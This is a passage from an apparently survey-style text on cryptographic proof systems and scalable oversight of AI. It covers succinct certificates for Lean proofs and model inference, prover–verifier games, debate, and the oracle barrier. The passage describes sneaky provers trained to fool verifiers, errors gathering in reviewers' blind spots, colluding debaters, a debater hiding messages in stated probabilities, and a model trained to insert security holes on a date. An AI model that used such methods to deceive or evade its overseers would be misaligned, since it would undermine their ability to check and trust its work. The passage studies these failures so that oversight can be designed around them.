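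Another set of discoveries remains secret. On 2 December, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed findings that affect cryptography in current use but pose no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods.

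Outsiders have tried to infer the target from a list of algorithms that the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators to look for in their systems. The list includes most elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521, and cryptography based on *pairings*. Pairings are operations on curve points that let a verifier check products of committed values, and some of the shortest proofs depend on them.

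- Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers thought. He reads the mention of pairings as another hint, because most pairing-based systems use groups of about that size.
- Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure. The NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and large RSA keys, so he would expect the same choices with or without a new attack.

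As of 4 December, no public paper described the weakness, and int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) leaves open whether it extends to pairings. Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, repeats a rumour that an N-bit curve provides N/3 bits of security instead of N/2. A 256-bit curve would then provide about 85 bits instead of 128, and Cook's rough estimates of the cost of an attack range from 10 million to a billion dollars. If the rumour is true and applies to the curves in a proof system, an attacker who paid this once could then forge proofs at will.

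STARKs rely on hash functions, and none of these findings is known to weaken a hash function. The NSA's list of algorithms to look for, as Valsorda quotes it, contains no hash functions. Anthropic and OpenAI say the secret weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency. One of those standards, SLH-DSA, builds digital signatures entirely from hash functions.

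This is only indirect evidence about Merkle trees, because SLH-DSA's designers avoided relying on collision resistance, which a Merkle commitment needs, and the standard does not use newer hash functions such as Poseidon. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not help an attacker find collisions in practice, because OpenAI's algorithm is no faster than exhaustive search at realistic sizes.

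Anthropic's November lattice papers concern problems on structured lattices. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) dismisses the immediate danger because an attack would need a quantum computer larger than the universe. The proof that Kilian's protocol withstands quantum provers uses hash functions based on Learning with Errors, whose standard form involves unstructured lattices.

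An elliptic-curve wrapper such as OpenVM's removes the protection a STARK gets from its hash functions, because an attacker who can forge the wrapper does not need to attack the STARK. An attacker can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them after a break, but an old proof remains good evidence if someone demonstrably checked it before any attack was feasible. A proof of unknown date is no longer good evidence after a break.

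*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) cites the new discrete-logarithm algorithm as a reason to question whether oversight of AI systems should rest on unproven cryptographic assumptions at all. Its protocol uses no cryptography, but it requires control over the machine that runs the prover.

### A missing constraint in Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a service on Ethereum that hides the link between a deposit of cryptocurrency and its withdrawal. Each deposit becomes a leaf of a Merkle tree. To withdraw, a user proves that they know the secret behind some leaf without revealing which one. The proof's constraints must therefore describe the hash function that builds the tree.

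In October 2019, Tornado.cash's developers discovered that their circuit's constraints did not force the output of a hash function to be correct. The circuit language, Circom, has one operator that assigns a value and adds a constraint to enforce it, and another that only assigns the value. A line in the shared library code for the hash function used the second operator for the function's output. Honest users' software still computed the correct hash, so ordinary tests passed. A dishonest user could replace the output with any number, including one that made an invented deposit appear to belong to the tree of deposits, and withdraw money that somebody else had paid in. *Tornado.cash got hacked. By us.* (2019) describes how the developers used the bug themselves to move the deposits to safety.

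Every forged withdrawal would have come with a valid proof that some numbers satisfied the constraints as written. That statement would have been true, so neither the proof system nor its cryptography had failed.

The same kind of error in a zkVM can be just as damaging. The earlier rule for switching between addition and multiplication was s(c − a − b) + (1 − s)(c − ab) = 0. If the designer forgets the companion rule s(1 − s) = 0, and nothing else fixes s, a prover with a = 2 and b = 3 only has to satisfy c = 6 − s. It can choose s = −94 and "prove" that the result is 100.

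To find such bugs, a tester has to act as a dishonest prover and look for a second set of values that satisfies the constraints for the same input but gives a different output. Formal verification can rule out a second output, but only relative to a specification of what the program should compute, and somebody still has to get that specification right.

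## Three kinds of long output: a formal proof, a model run and a contract

A succinct argument can confirm only a statement that somebody has written down exactly. This limit matters to an *overseer*, a person or weaker model judging the work of a more capable AI system, because correctness can be stated much more exactly for some long outputs than for others. All the constructions so far combine an encoding that spreads errors out, local rules that define an error, and a commitment that fixes the output before any questions are asked. A formal proof and the record of a neural network's run allow all three. A legal contract allows a commitment, but it has no agreed encoding and no complete set of rules.

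### A formal proof

A proof assistant such as Lean treats a theorem as a type and a proof as a program of that type, so checking a proof means running a type checker. The type checker accepts each step only if it follows by a fixed rule. It is an ordinary program, and its run has an execution trace like any other, which a prover can turn into a STARK. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *microLean and macroLean*, write the claim as

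there is a p such that typecheck(T, p) = true,

where T is the theorem and p is a proof of it. The theorem is public, and the proof is the witness.

Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh built the first system of this kind, zkPi, at Stanford in 2024. According to their abstract in SoS-VO's *2025 Best Scientific Cybersecurity Paper Competition Winner*, zkPi handled 57.9% of the theorems in Lean's standard library and 14.1% of those in mathlib, the main library of formal mathematics, within 4.5 minutes each. Its designers wrote the constraints by hand and left out several features of Lean, including quotient types, which let a mathematician treat 1/2 and 2/4 as the same number.

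Wang and colleagues avoided the handwritten constraints in a system called macroLean. It runs an existing Lean type checker inside the zkVM SP1, so it covers the whole language. The certificate includes a hash of the type checker, a hash of its input and an identifier for the theorem. A cheating prover therefore cannot substitute a doctored checker or present a proof of one theorem as a proof of another. For the theorem that n + m = m + n for all natural numbers, the costs were:

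| Method | Time to produce the certificate | Time to check | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean itself, reading the full proof | none | 2.6 ms | 61 KB |
| A simplified checker in a special-purpose language | 67 s | 576 ms | 3.5 MB |
| macroLean, STARK only | 120 s | 135 ms | 5.6 MB |
| macroLean, STARK wrapped in a PlonK proof | 957 s | 276 ms | 4 KB |

For a theorem this small, the certificate doesn't help the overseer, because running Lean directly takes about a hundredth of the time. But the wrapped certificate was about 4 kilobytes and took about 0.3 seconds to check for each of the three theorems tested, while Lean's work grows with the length of the proof. A succinct certificate should therefore save the overseer time on very long proofs, if someone has the resources to produce it.

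*Ix*, a platform its developers still label pre-alpha, is meant to reduce all of mathlib, about two million lines, to a certificate of roughly one kilobyte that takes under 100 milliseconds to check. For the last step, they have in mind a Groth16 proof, which takes 256 bytes. But Groth16 uses pairings, so the certificate would depend on the kind of elliptic curve that came under suspicion in autumn 2026.

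For now, these systems are mainly useful to people who want to keep a proof secret. In March 2026, for instance, Google announced a faster quantum algorithm for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography and proved that it had the algorithm without revealing it. Wang and colleagues recount that Google's code for the proof contained bugs. Trail of Bits exploited them to produce a valid proof that it knew an even more efficient algorithm, although it had no such algorithm.

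### Reading the theorem

Someone still has to read the theorem, however short the certificate is. In Lean's natural numbers, 3 − 5 equals 0, and a reader who forgets this can misunderstand any statement that contains a subtraction. A theorem that assumes something impossible, such as a number that is both even and odd, is worse, because anything follows from that assumption. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), which describes a large collaboration in formal mathematics, calls a verified proof of a flawed statement mathematically meaningless.

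The amount to read varies enormously. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line and uses only whole numbers and powers. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes a much harder case, a theorem behind a famous result about interactive proofs whose provers share quantum entanglement. AI agents wrote all the Lean code. Lean checked the proof, and a separate program confirmed that the proved statement matched a target declared elsewhere. Neither check could establish whether the target meant the same as the theorem in the original paper, so one of that paper's authors and the project's team traced every definition in the statement down to Lean's primitives.

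An AI-written verification of VEIL, a proof protocol from the company Succinct, left its developers with the same task. Dalal, Hemo and colleagues warn in *VEIL* that nothing guarantees that the Lean statements match their paper or any implementation. They published a document setting out the statements for human auditors.

The overseer therefore needs to read only the statement and its definitions instead of the whole proof. Von Hippel, in *Proofs, Not Prayers*, wants to do the same for software by requiring an AI system to deliver each program with a machine-checked proof that it is free of certain vulnerabilities and unintended behaviours. He concedes that this works only for properties people can state formally. It would not stop a model from teaching someone to make a chemical weapon, for example.

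### A model's run

A neural network performs a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, most of them in multiplications of large matrices. Each step of its run therefore follows an exact local rule, and a company can prove that a network with certain weights produced a certain output from a given input. The company publishes a commitment to the weights in advance, which lets it keep them secret but prevents it from switching to others. Some functions, such as exponentials, are awkward to express with additions and multiplications, so the prover instead shows that each pair of input and output appears in a fixed table.

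Language models usually choose each *token*, a word or part of a word, partly at random, so the claim must include the source of the randomness. Otherwise the company could run the model many times, pick the answer it liked best and produce a valid proof for it.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, an earlier system, took 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. The proof was 183 kilobytes and took 2.4 seconds to check. The paper proposes a much faster method, in which the prover builds a Merkle tree over the values that the network computed during the run, then opens only those along a path through the network, together with the weights that connect them. Committing to the run took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took about 12 milliseconds, but the proof grew to 3.4 megabytes.

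The fast method gives a weaker guarantee because it samples the run itself rather than an encoding of it. A few openings should expose a company that secretly uses a smaller, cheaper model, since that changes nearly every value, but they will almost always miss a change to a single value among billions.

Dividing the work also saves time. *NanoZK* (2026) splits the run at the boundaries between layers, commits to the values at each boundary and proves each layer separately. With one machine per layer, the total time is the model's ordinary running time plus the time taken by the slowest proof. Each proof is about 6.9 kilobytes for layers up to 768 values wide, the width of the smallest GPT-2 model. That model has 12 layers, so its proofs would total about 83 kilobytes.

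Proving that GPT-2, a model from 2019, computed one token correctly took about an hour in 2023 and 1.5 seconds in 2026. At the 2026 rate, proving an answer of 1,000 tokens would still take 25 minutes, and today's leading models are far larger.

Even a proof that took no compute or time to produce would certify only which computation took place. If a network answers that 7 × 8 is 54, the proof that it gave this answer is still valid. If someone has trained a network to insert security holes into code on a certain date, the proofs of its runs on that date are valid too. To certify that the answer is right or the model well-intentioned, someone would have to express that property as constraints on the run, and nobody knows how to do this for intentions.

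Knowing which computation took place can still be useful. A customer can confirm that the answer came from the model they paid for. A regulator that has tested one set of weights can confirm that a company is using those weights. The assurance then comes from the regulator's tests, and the proof shows that those tests apply to the deployed system.

### A contract

*How to Avoid Debate* uses a long legal contract as its example of an output that takes too much work to check. If a developer were training a model to write such contracts, a person would have to read every passage of each one to decide whether it deserves a reward, because one bad passage can spoil the whole document.

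Committing to a contract's text is easy, since a hash fixes every word. Encoding it is also easy but does not help, because even a terrible contract encodes to a valid codeword. A bad line in a STARK causes errors almost everywhere only because it breaks a rule.

Some rules for contracts are exact. A program can check that every cross-reference has a target, that each defined term has one definition and that the instalments add up to the price. But whether a clause is fair, enforceable or what the client wanted depends on the law, the client's intentions and facts outside the document. Lawyers disagree about such questions, and no list of local rules settles them.

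The overseer can still read passages at random. Suppose a contract has 1,000 passages and a careful lawyer, who recognises every bad passage on sight, reads 100 of them:

| Bad passages in the contract | Probability that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 29 | 95.5% |
| 50 | 99.6% |

If all 100 passages are fine, the lawyer can be fairly confident that fewer than 29 of the 1,000 are bad, because a contract with 29 or more would pass this check less than 5% of the time. The check therefore limits the likely share of bad passages to less than about 3%, but it can't show that there are none.

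An error rate below 3% may be good enough for a set of product descriptions, where each mistake does limited harm. In a contract, a single clause that lets the other side leave without paying can matter more than all the others. Sampling therefore suits tasks where a few errors don't ruin the result. Some oversight protocols require computations to be robust in this sense.

The calculation also assumes that a bad passage looks bad on its own. Suppose clause 12 gives the customer 30 days to report defects, while clause 640, under the heading "Delivery", provides that goods count as accepted after 14 days and that acceptance ends all claims. Either clause would be unremarkable without the other, but together they cut the customer's time to report defects from 30 days to 14.

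A random sample of 100 clauses has about a 1% chance of including both clause 12 and clause 640. If a problem only shows when three clauses are read together, the chance of sampling all three is about 0.1%. The lawyer can improve the odds by following the definitions and cross-references in each sampled clause, but these two clauses do not refer to each other. A contract with 1,000 clauses has 499,500 pairs, and nobody has a rule that picks out the dangerous ones.

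### Answers that come with their own proof

Some developers have tried to train models to produce answers that are easier to check. If a task already has a proof system, a model can learn to use it. Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum called these *self-proving models* in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024).

Suppose, for example, that a model outputs 18 as the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198, with the numbers 4 and −5 as a proof. The verifier confirms that 18 divides both numbers and that 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. By this equation, any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides 18, so no common divisor is larger than 18.

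*How to Avoid Debate* explains that self-proving models keep the usual soundness guarantee but require completeness only for most inputs from some distribution. Training therefore affects how often the model proves a correct answer, but not how easily a false proof gets through, because the verifier is a fixed program. However, somebody must first design a proof system for the task, and nobody has one for contracts.

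### Prover–verifier games

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, replaced the fixed verifier with a small language model that learns to judge solutions written in ordinary prose. Their provers were large models from the GPT-4 family, and their main verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. The task was grade-school mathematics with known answers. Each round of training had two phases:

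1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the provers of all earlier rounds.
2. The prover receives a prompt that assigns it one of two roles at random. In the "helpful" role it earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that the verifier finds convincing.

The definitions of completeness and soundness resemble those of interactive proofs, but this soundness covers only provers from the same family of models. Kirchner and colleagues measured it with three kinds of attack. A verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute resisted all three after the initial round, for as long as the attacks ran. A verifier with a thousandth remained vulnerable to two of them until the fourth round. The method stopped working at both extremes, because training became unstable when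 the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the compute, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round.

A verifier can also score well by recognising the author's style, without checking any mathematics. By the end of the first round, a tiny classifier could tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones almost perfectly by superficial features. In the last round the classifier did no better than chance, so the verifier could no longer rely on style.

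The researchers also tested whether solutions that a small model can check are easier for people to check. They gave 75 contractors a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions, with 45 seconds to judge whether each was correct, and collected 15,983 judgments. Over the rounds, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged these about as well as the solutions of the untrained prover, which solved far fewer problems.

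A model that Kirchner and colleagues trained only for correct answers scored higher, but its solutions became hard to follow. It began to solve each problem in several ways, and later its text was largely unintelligible. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that the contractors made nearly twice as many errors on such solutions as on less optimised ones. The game kept the text readable but achieved only half of the improvement in accuracy, a loss researchers call the *legibility tax*.

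Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid the tax by separating the two jobs, as Kirchner and colleagues had suggested. They first trained a solver only to be correct. A second model, the translator, then learned to rewrite the solver's work in a checkable form without changing its answer. On 1,024 test problems, the results were:

| System | Correct answers |
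|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover–verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so accuracy barely fell. It is less certain that the text became easier to check, because Kim and Lee ran no study with people and judged the solutions only by inspection. They also note that their version of the ordinary game didn't let the prover reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of its low score. A translated solution is a new argument for the answer, so it may not reflect how the solver found it.

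### Errors that survive review

Training a model to satisfy a reviewer removes the errors that the reviewer notices and leaves the others. The remaining errors then gather wherever the reviewer looks least or understands least. Suppose a model's work contains 90 conspicuous errors, each of which the reviewer notices 90% of the time, and 10 subtle ones, each of which the reviewer notices 10% of the time. If each round of training removes exactly the errors that the reviewer noticed, the averages develop as follows:

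| Rounds of training | Conspicuous errors | Subtle errors | Errors noticed | Share noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 82 | 82% |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 1.6 | 18% |

The number of errors falls from 100 to 9. But a reviewer who still expects to notice 82% of errors would conclude from the last row that only about two exist. More reading by the same reviewer, or by others with the same blind spots, won't correct this estimate. Checking more outputs from the same model may not help either, because they can all contain the same unnoticed mistake.

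Kirchner and colleagues observed something similar in their sneaky prover, which had an explicit incentive to deceive. They had GPT-4 rate small portions of the prover's incorrect solutions. Over the training rounds, the average portion became more valid, while the worst portion of each solution stayed bad. Early solutions contained several obvious mistakes, whereas later ones typically had a single flaw in otherwise sound reasoning. Training against a reader thus had the opposite effect to a PCP, which turns one error into many.

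Ten contractors in a pilot study also found it harder to spot the flaws in later rounds. This is weak evidence because the contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected them.

The overseer can answer part of the objection by picking passages at random after the text is fixed, so that an author gains nothing by moving errors into an appendix that reviewers usually skip. Random selection does not help when the reviewer reads the flawed passage and finds nothing wrong with it.

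The prover–verifier game is a way to look for such errors. Each deception that fools the verifier helps train the next one, and attacks took longer to succeed in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that sneaky solutions could also help train models to criticise other models' work. The game covers only the deceptions that the sneaky prover finds, and the researchers acknowledge that they have no simple way to test a verifier against all possible provers.

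The source of the reward also matters. In their main experiment, Kirchner and colleagues used an answer key to determine which solutions were correct, so a convincing mistake earned the helpful prover nothing. In another version, they rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier. Human accuracy then did not improve significantly over the rounds, although this result comes from the same flawed pilot.

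For formal proofs, the objection applies mainly to the theorem statement. Lean rejects a proof with a subtle error, however persuasive it looks to a person, unless the checker has a bug. But if a model writes both the theorem and the proof, and is rewarded when Lean accepts them, it has an incentive to write a theorem that looks right but is easier to prove. The overseer can remove this incentive by choosing the statement before the model starts work.

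Contracts have neither an answer key nor a proof checker like Lean. Kirchner and colleagues hope that models trained to be checkable on tasks with known answers would stay checkable on tasks without known answers, but they trained on a single set of mathematics problems and did not test this.

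## When correctness depends on human judgment: the oracle barrier and debate

No list of rules settles whether a contract is good, but a client can still write down an exact procedure for reviewing one. The client shows each of the contract's 1,000 clauses to a lawyer, asks whether it is acceptable, and approves the contract if every answer is yes. This procedure is an ordinary program except at the steps where the lawyer answers. Complexity theorists model such a step as a question to an *oracle*, which returns an answer in one step and whose workings nobody can inspect. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) applies this model to AI oversight. In the paper, the program is a set of instructions in natural language, and the oracle stands for human judgment or another outside source, such as a search engine or a sensor.

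A proof system *relativizes* if its guarantees hold for programs that consult an oracle, no matter which oracle it is. The PCP theorem does not relativize, and neither do the succinct arguments built on it.

### Why a black box has no encoding

To encode a computation, the prover replaces each logical step with a polynomial, so "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These formulas give the right result for the bits 0 and 1, but they also have values at every other field element, which the verifier uses in its random checks.

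Suppose a program puts a question of two bits to an oracle O. There are four possible questions, each with an answer. If the verifier works modulo 17 and picks x = 5 and y = 9, "x and y" has the value 45, which is 11. The oracle has no value there, because no question has 5 as its first bit. Exactly one polynomial of degree at most 1 in each variable matches the four answers, and its value at this point is

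15 · O(0,0) + 15 · O(0,1) + 11 · O(1,0) + 11 · O(1,1).

Computing this one value takes all four answers. For questions of 300 bits, it would take 2^300.

The prover can instead list the oracle's answers in the trace as ordinary data. A STARK then proves that the output follows from the listed answers, but not that the lawyer would give those answers, because no constraint describes the lawyer.

### One false answer

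If a program asks the oracle N yes-or-no questions and outputs the *parity* of the answers (whether the number of yes answers is odd or even), the prover can flip the output by changing one answer, and the rest of the proof is still valid. A verifier that asks the oracle k of the N questions, chosen at random, finds the false answer with probability k/N. This is the same as the probability of finding one bad line by reading k random lines of a plain record with N lines.

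Encoding the list doesn't help. The codewords of the true and false lists differ almost everywhere, but the verifier has only the false codeword, and computing even one entry of the true codeword for comparison can require all N answers.

*The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992) gives an argument that rules out every other method too, including methods with many rounds of messages. Take two oracles that differ only in their answer to one question q. A claim about the parity is then true for one oracle and false for the other. When the claim is false, a cheating prover can behave exactly as an honest prover would with the other oracle, and the verifier cannot tell the two cases apart unless it asks q.

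A verifier that accepts true claims with probability above 2/3 and false ones with probability below 1/3 must therefore ask q with probability above 1/3. The same holds for each of the N questions, so the verifier asks more than N/3 of them on average. If honest provers always succeed, a soundness error of s requires at least (1 − s)N questions, which random sampling achieves. The cheating prover needs hardly more computing power than the honest one, so accepting an argument instead of a proof does not reduce the number of questions.

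The parity of a lawyer's answers has no practical use, but the client's procedure has the same weakness. If all 1,000 clauses are acceptable, changing any single answer reverses the verdict, so a proof that the contract is acceptable requires more than 333 questions on average. Proving that the contract is unacceptable takes a single question, because the prover can name a bad clause and the verifier can ask the lawyer about it.

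### The impossibility theorems

Chang and colleagues applied the argument to the parity of the answers to all 2^n questions of n bits. A machine with little memory can work through the questions one by one, so the problem is in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. A polynomial-time verifier can ask only a tiny fraction of the questions. Shamir proved that interactive proofs without oracles can establish exactly the claims in PSPACE, a result known as IP = PSPACE. This equality fails with probability 1 when a random oracle is added. The final version of the paper, published in 1994, also covers proofs with several separated provers.

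Chiesa and Liu (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Probabilistic Proofs in Relativized Worlds*, showed that for some computations of t steps that query a random oracle, no PCP or IOP has a verifier whose running time grows more slowly than t. If the claim also involves a witness, the number of positions the verifier reads cannot grow more slowly than t either.

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, extended this to arguments. For some computations of t steps, the verifier must ask the oracle a number of questions proportional to t, even if the argument is long and the verifier is slow. For some claims with a witness, the argument must have length proportional to t, however many questions the verifier asks. Both limits hold for interactive arguments and for arguments that only have to resist provers with bounded computing power.

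Designers of recursive proofs avoid the barrier by replacing the random oracle with a real hash function and writing its internal steps as constraints. Chiesa and Liu see their theorems as evidence that tailoring such functions to the proof system is unavoidable. This workaround fails when the oracle is a human judge, such as a lawyer, because nobody can write that person's internal steps as constraints.

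### Oracles that are polynomials

Aaronson and Wigderson proved that the classical theorems still hold if the verifier can also query a low-degree extension of the oracle, a polynomial like the one above that matches the oracle's answers and is defined at every field element. Guan and colleagues cite this as the main positive result for interactive proofs with oracles.

The extension makes parity easy to check. Suppose there are 2^20 questions, about a million, and the field is the integers modulo 2^31 − 1. The number of yes answers is the sum of the extension over all the questions. In 20 rounds, the sum-check protocol reduces a claim about this sum to a claim about one random point, with an error below one in 100 million. The verifier then asks the oracle for the value at that point, so it makes one query instead of more than 300,000. *How to Avoid Debate* gives a succinct argument that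 needs only one query for any efficient computation, provided that the oracle itself is a low-degree polynomial. Chen, Chiesa and Spooner had earlier studied succinct arguments for a random oracle with this structure in *On Succinct Non-Interactive Arguments in Relativized Worlds*.

Somebody has to supply the extension. A trusted party could compute it for a fixed database by reading every entry once, but for a person, each value of the extension would combine that person's answers to every question anyone could ask.

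### Which tasks need an arbitrary oracle

*How to Avoid Debate* quotes the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) as saying that an interactive proof result must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. The verifiers are people, and we can ask them questions but cannot evaluate their judgment at field elements. Guan and colleagues add that nobody knows what capabilities future AI systems will have, so a guarantee should hold for any black box. The AISI team offers this as a heuristic and exempts tasks that have a stronger verifier than a person.

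Many tasks fall under that exemption:

- Formal proofs and model runs consult nothing except known programs.
- A program that looks things up in a fixed database does not need an oracle if a trusted publisher has released the root of a Merkle tree over it. Each lookup then comes with an authentication path, which constraints can check. The live web has no such root.
- A neural network that predicts human ratings is a known computation, so a prover can certify its output. The proof says nothing about cases where the prediction differs from what a person would say.

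The remaining case is fresh human judgment. A random oracle is a pessimistic model of it, because the oracle's answers to different questions are unrelated, whereas a lawyer who objects to one clause will probably object to a similar one. But the argument with two oracles works without randomness, since it needs only two possible situations that differ in a single answer, such as 1,000 good clauses and the same clauses with one made bad. The heuristic is therefore right for tasks of this kind, at least if a single prover must establish that nothing is wrong.

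### A second prover with the opposite goal

Adding a second prover may help, because it can show that a contract is unacceptable by pointing to one bad clause, whereas a single prover has no quick way to show that every clause is acceptable. In *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI models defend opposite answers and a human judge decides who has won. Suppose Alice claims that the contract is acceptable and Bob objects to clause 617. The lawyer reads that clause and, if it is acceptable, declares Alice the winner.

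Debate can also check the parity of a million answers. Alice states the parity of the whole list and of each half, and the judge checks that the parities of the halves add up to the parity of the whole. Bob picks the half he disputes, and Alice splits it again. After 20 rounds only one answer is left, and the judge checks it with a single question to the oracle. If Alice's total is wrong, at least one of her claims about the two halves is wrong in every round, so Bob can always pick a false one. If all her claims are true, she passes the final check whichever halves Bob picks.

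The original theorem is that debates with a polynomial-time judge decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. Every such problem translates into a statement of the form "there is an x₁ such that for every y₁ there is an x₂ …" followed by a formula. One debater chooses the x values, the other chooses the y values, and the judge evaluates the formula once. The debater who is right can always win. The same argument works when the formula contains questions to an oracle, so the theorem relativizes.

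However, the theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly. With 100 yes-or-no choices, finding the best move may require searching 2^100 possible games, so an honest debater with limited computing power could lose.

### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues removed this requirement for computations that a person could in principle check by reading a full record. Alice writes out the record, Bob points to one step, and the verifier checks only that step. The honest debater does little more work than the computation itself and still wins against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Here T is the number of steps, S the memory used and l the length of a question to the oracle, and the table omits constant factors:

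| Oracle's answers | Cross-examination | Honest debater's time | Verifier's time | Verifier's questions to the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | no | T log T | S log T | constant |
| Fixed | yes | T log T | l log T | constant |
| Random | yes | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

*Cross-examination*, which Barnes and Christiano introduced to debate in 2020, means questioning separate copies of a debater that cannot communicate with each other. The same methods work if Alice has to find the solution herself before justifying it.

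The last row covers human judges who do not always agree. Alice states the probability that a judge would say yes, for example a 3/4 chance that a rater would find a clear flaw in a scientific study. If Bob objects, the verifier asks many raters and compares the result with her figure. K measures how sensitive the final output is to these probabilities. If each answer's probability shifts by at most δ, the output's probability shifts by at most Kδ. K can be as large as T, and the verifier saves questions only when K grows more slowly than √T.

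The contract procedure fails this condition. If a lawyer wrongly rejects one good clause in 1,000, the probability of approving a perfect contract falls from 100% to 37%. K is therefore above 600, and K² is far more than the 1,000 questions the debate was meant to save. Taking the majority of many answers to each question makes K small again if lawyers mostly agree about each clause. But even for K = 1, the constants in the published protocol are so large that the verifier collects about 20 million answers to settle one objection.

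The judge's reading time is a smaller problem. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits a judge must read when the answers are fixed. For a circuit with s gates, log₂ s + 3 bits are enough. They consist of Bob's message naming one gate, the value Alice gave for it, and the values of its two inputs. A judge who reads b bits can take at most 2^b positions into account, so the judge must read at least log₂ n bits for a function that depends on all n of its input bits. For the parity of 2^20 bits, the judge reads between 20 and 23 bits.

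### The need for an honest and capable opponent

All of these results assume that one debater argues for the truth. *How to Avoid Debate* objects that this requires two equally able models with suitable incentives, and that lying must be harder than refuting a lie. Guan and colleagues point out that the verifier in effect has a powerful AI on its side, but oversight matters most when no AI can be trusted. If Bob colludes with Alice, or has the same blind spot, he never mentions clause 617 and the lawyer never reads it. A lawyer who samples 100 clauses at random still has a 10% chance of finding it. *How to Avoid Debate* therefore returns to a single prover, although its protocols cover fewer computations.

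Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) show in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that the theorems about debate do not guarantee that training will supply the honest opponent. Advocates of debate expect it to, because a model rewarded for winning should learn to expose errors, but there may be a winning strategy that no training process can find. The paper constructs cases in which opposed debaters never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a constant number of mistakes.

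Human judges can also carry out a check wrongly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the oracle model ignores this possibility by treating human judgments as defining what is correct. Lechner and colleagues found that such errors can cause more mistakes in debate than in ordinary online learning, where k wrong labels cause about k extra mistakes in the long run. In debate, for any constant d, there are problems that a learner masters after d mistakes with a reliable judge, but in which k misjudged rounds cause a number of mistakes proportional to dk.

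A correct verdict may not be enough either. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) examines the version with random answers, in which the verifier tolerates small errors in the probabilities Alice states. Alice can adjust these probabilities within that tolerance to send the judge a message unrelated to the question. She can convey very little in each round, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

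### Flaws that nobody can find

Doubly-efficient debate requires Alice to write out every step. Recursive debate, as in the parity example, lets her state only the claims that Bob disputes, which makes much longer arguments possible. But it also lets her hide a flaw that neither debater can find.

Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large secret primes. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob can run a fast primality test, so he knows that at least one of these claims is false. To win, he must pick a range that contains a factor, then the right part of that range, and so on, which amounts to factoring the number. No known method can do this in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. Alice doesn't know the factors either, so she can make a bad argument without knowing where it fails.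 Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. It arose unplanned in early experiments on debate, and UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists a solution among what a safety argument based on debate still needs.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) have Bob estimate probabilities instead of locating the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into parts, and Bob, the estimator, states how probable each part is. Alice must then pick a part and say whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this on the chosen part until a human judges the last one. Alice earns points according to how wrong Bob's estimates are, but only if she got the direction right.

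In the prime number example, Bob gives each of the ten ranges a 1/10 chance of containing the factor. Alice cannot tell which range contains it, so she will probably pick one that doesn't, where Bob's estimate is off by only 1/10. After another split, his estimate is off by only 1/100. If neither side can find the flaw, Alice earns almost nothing.

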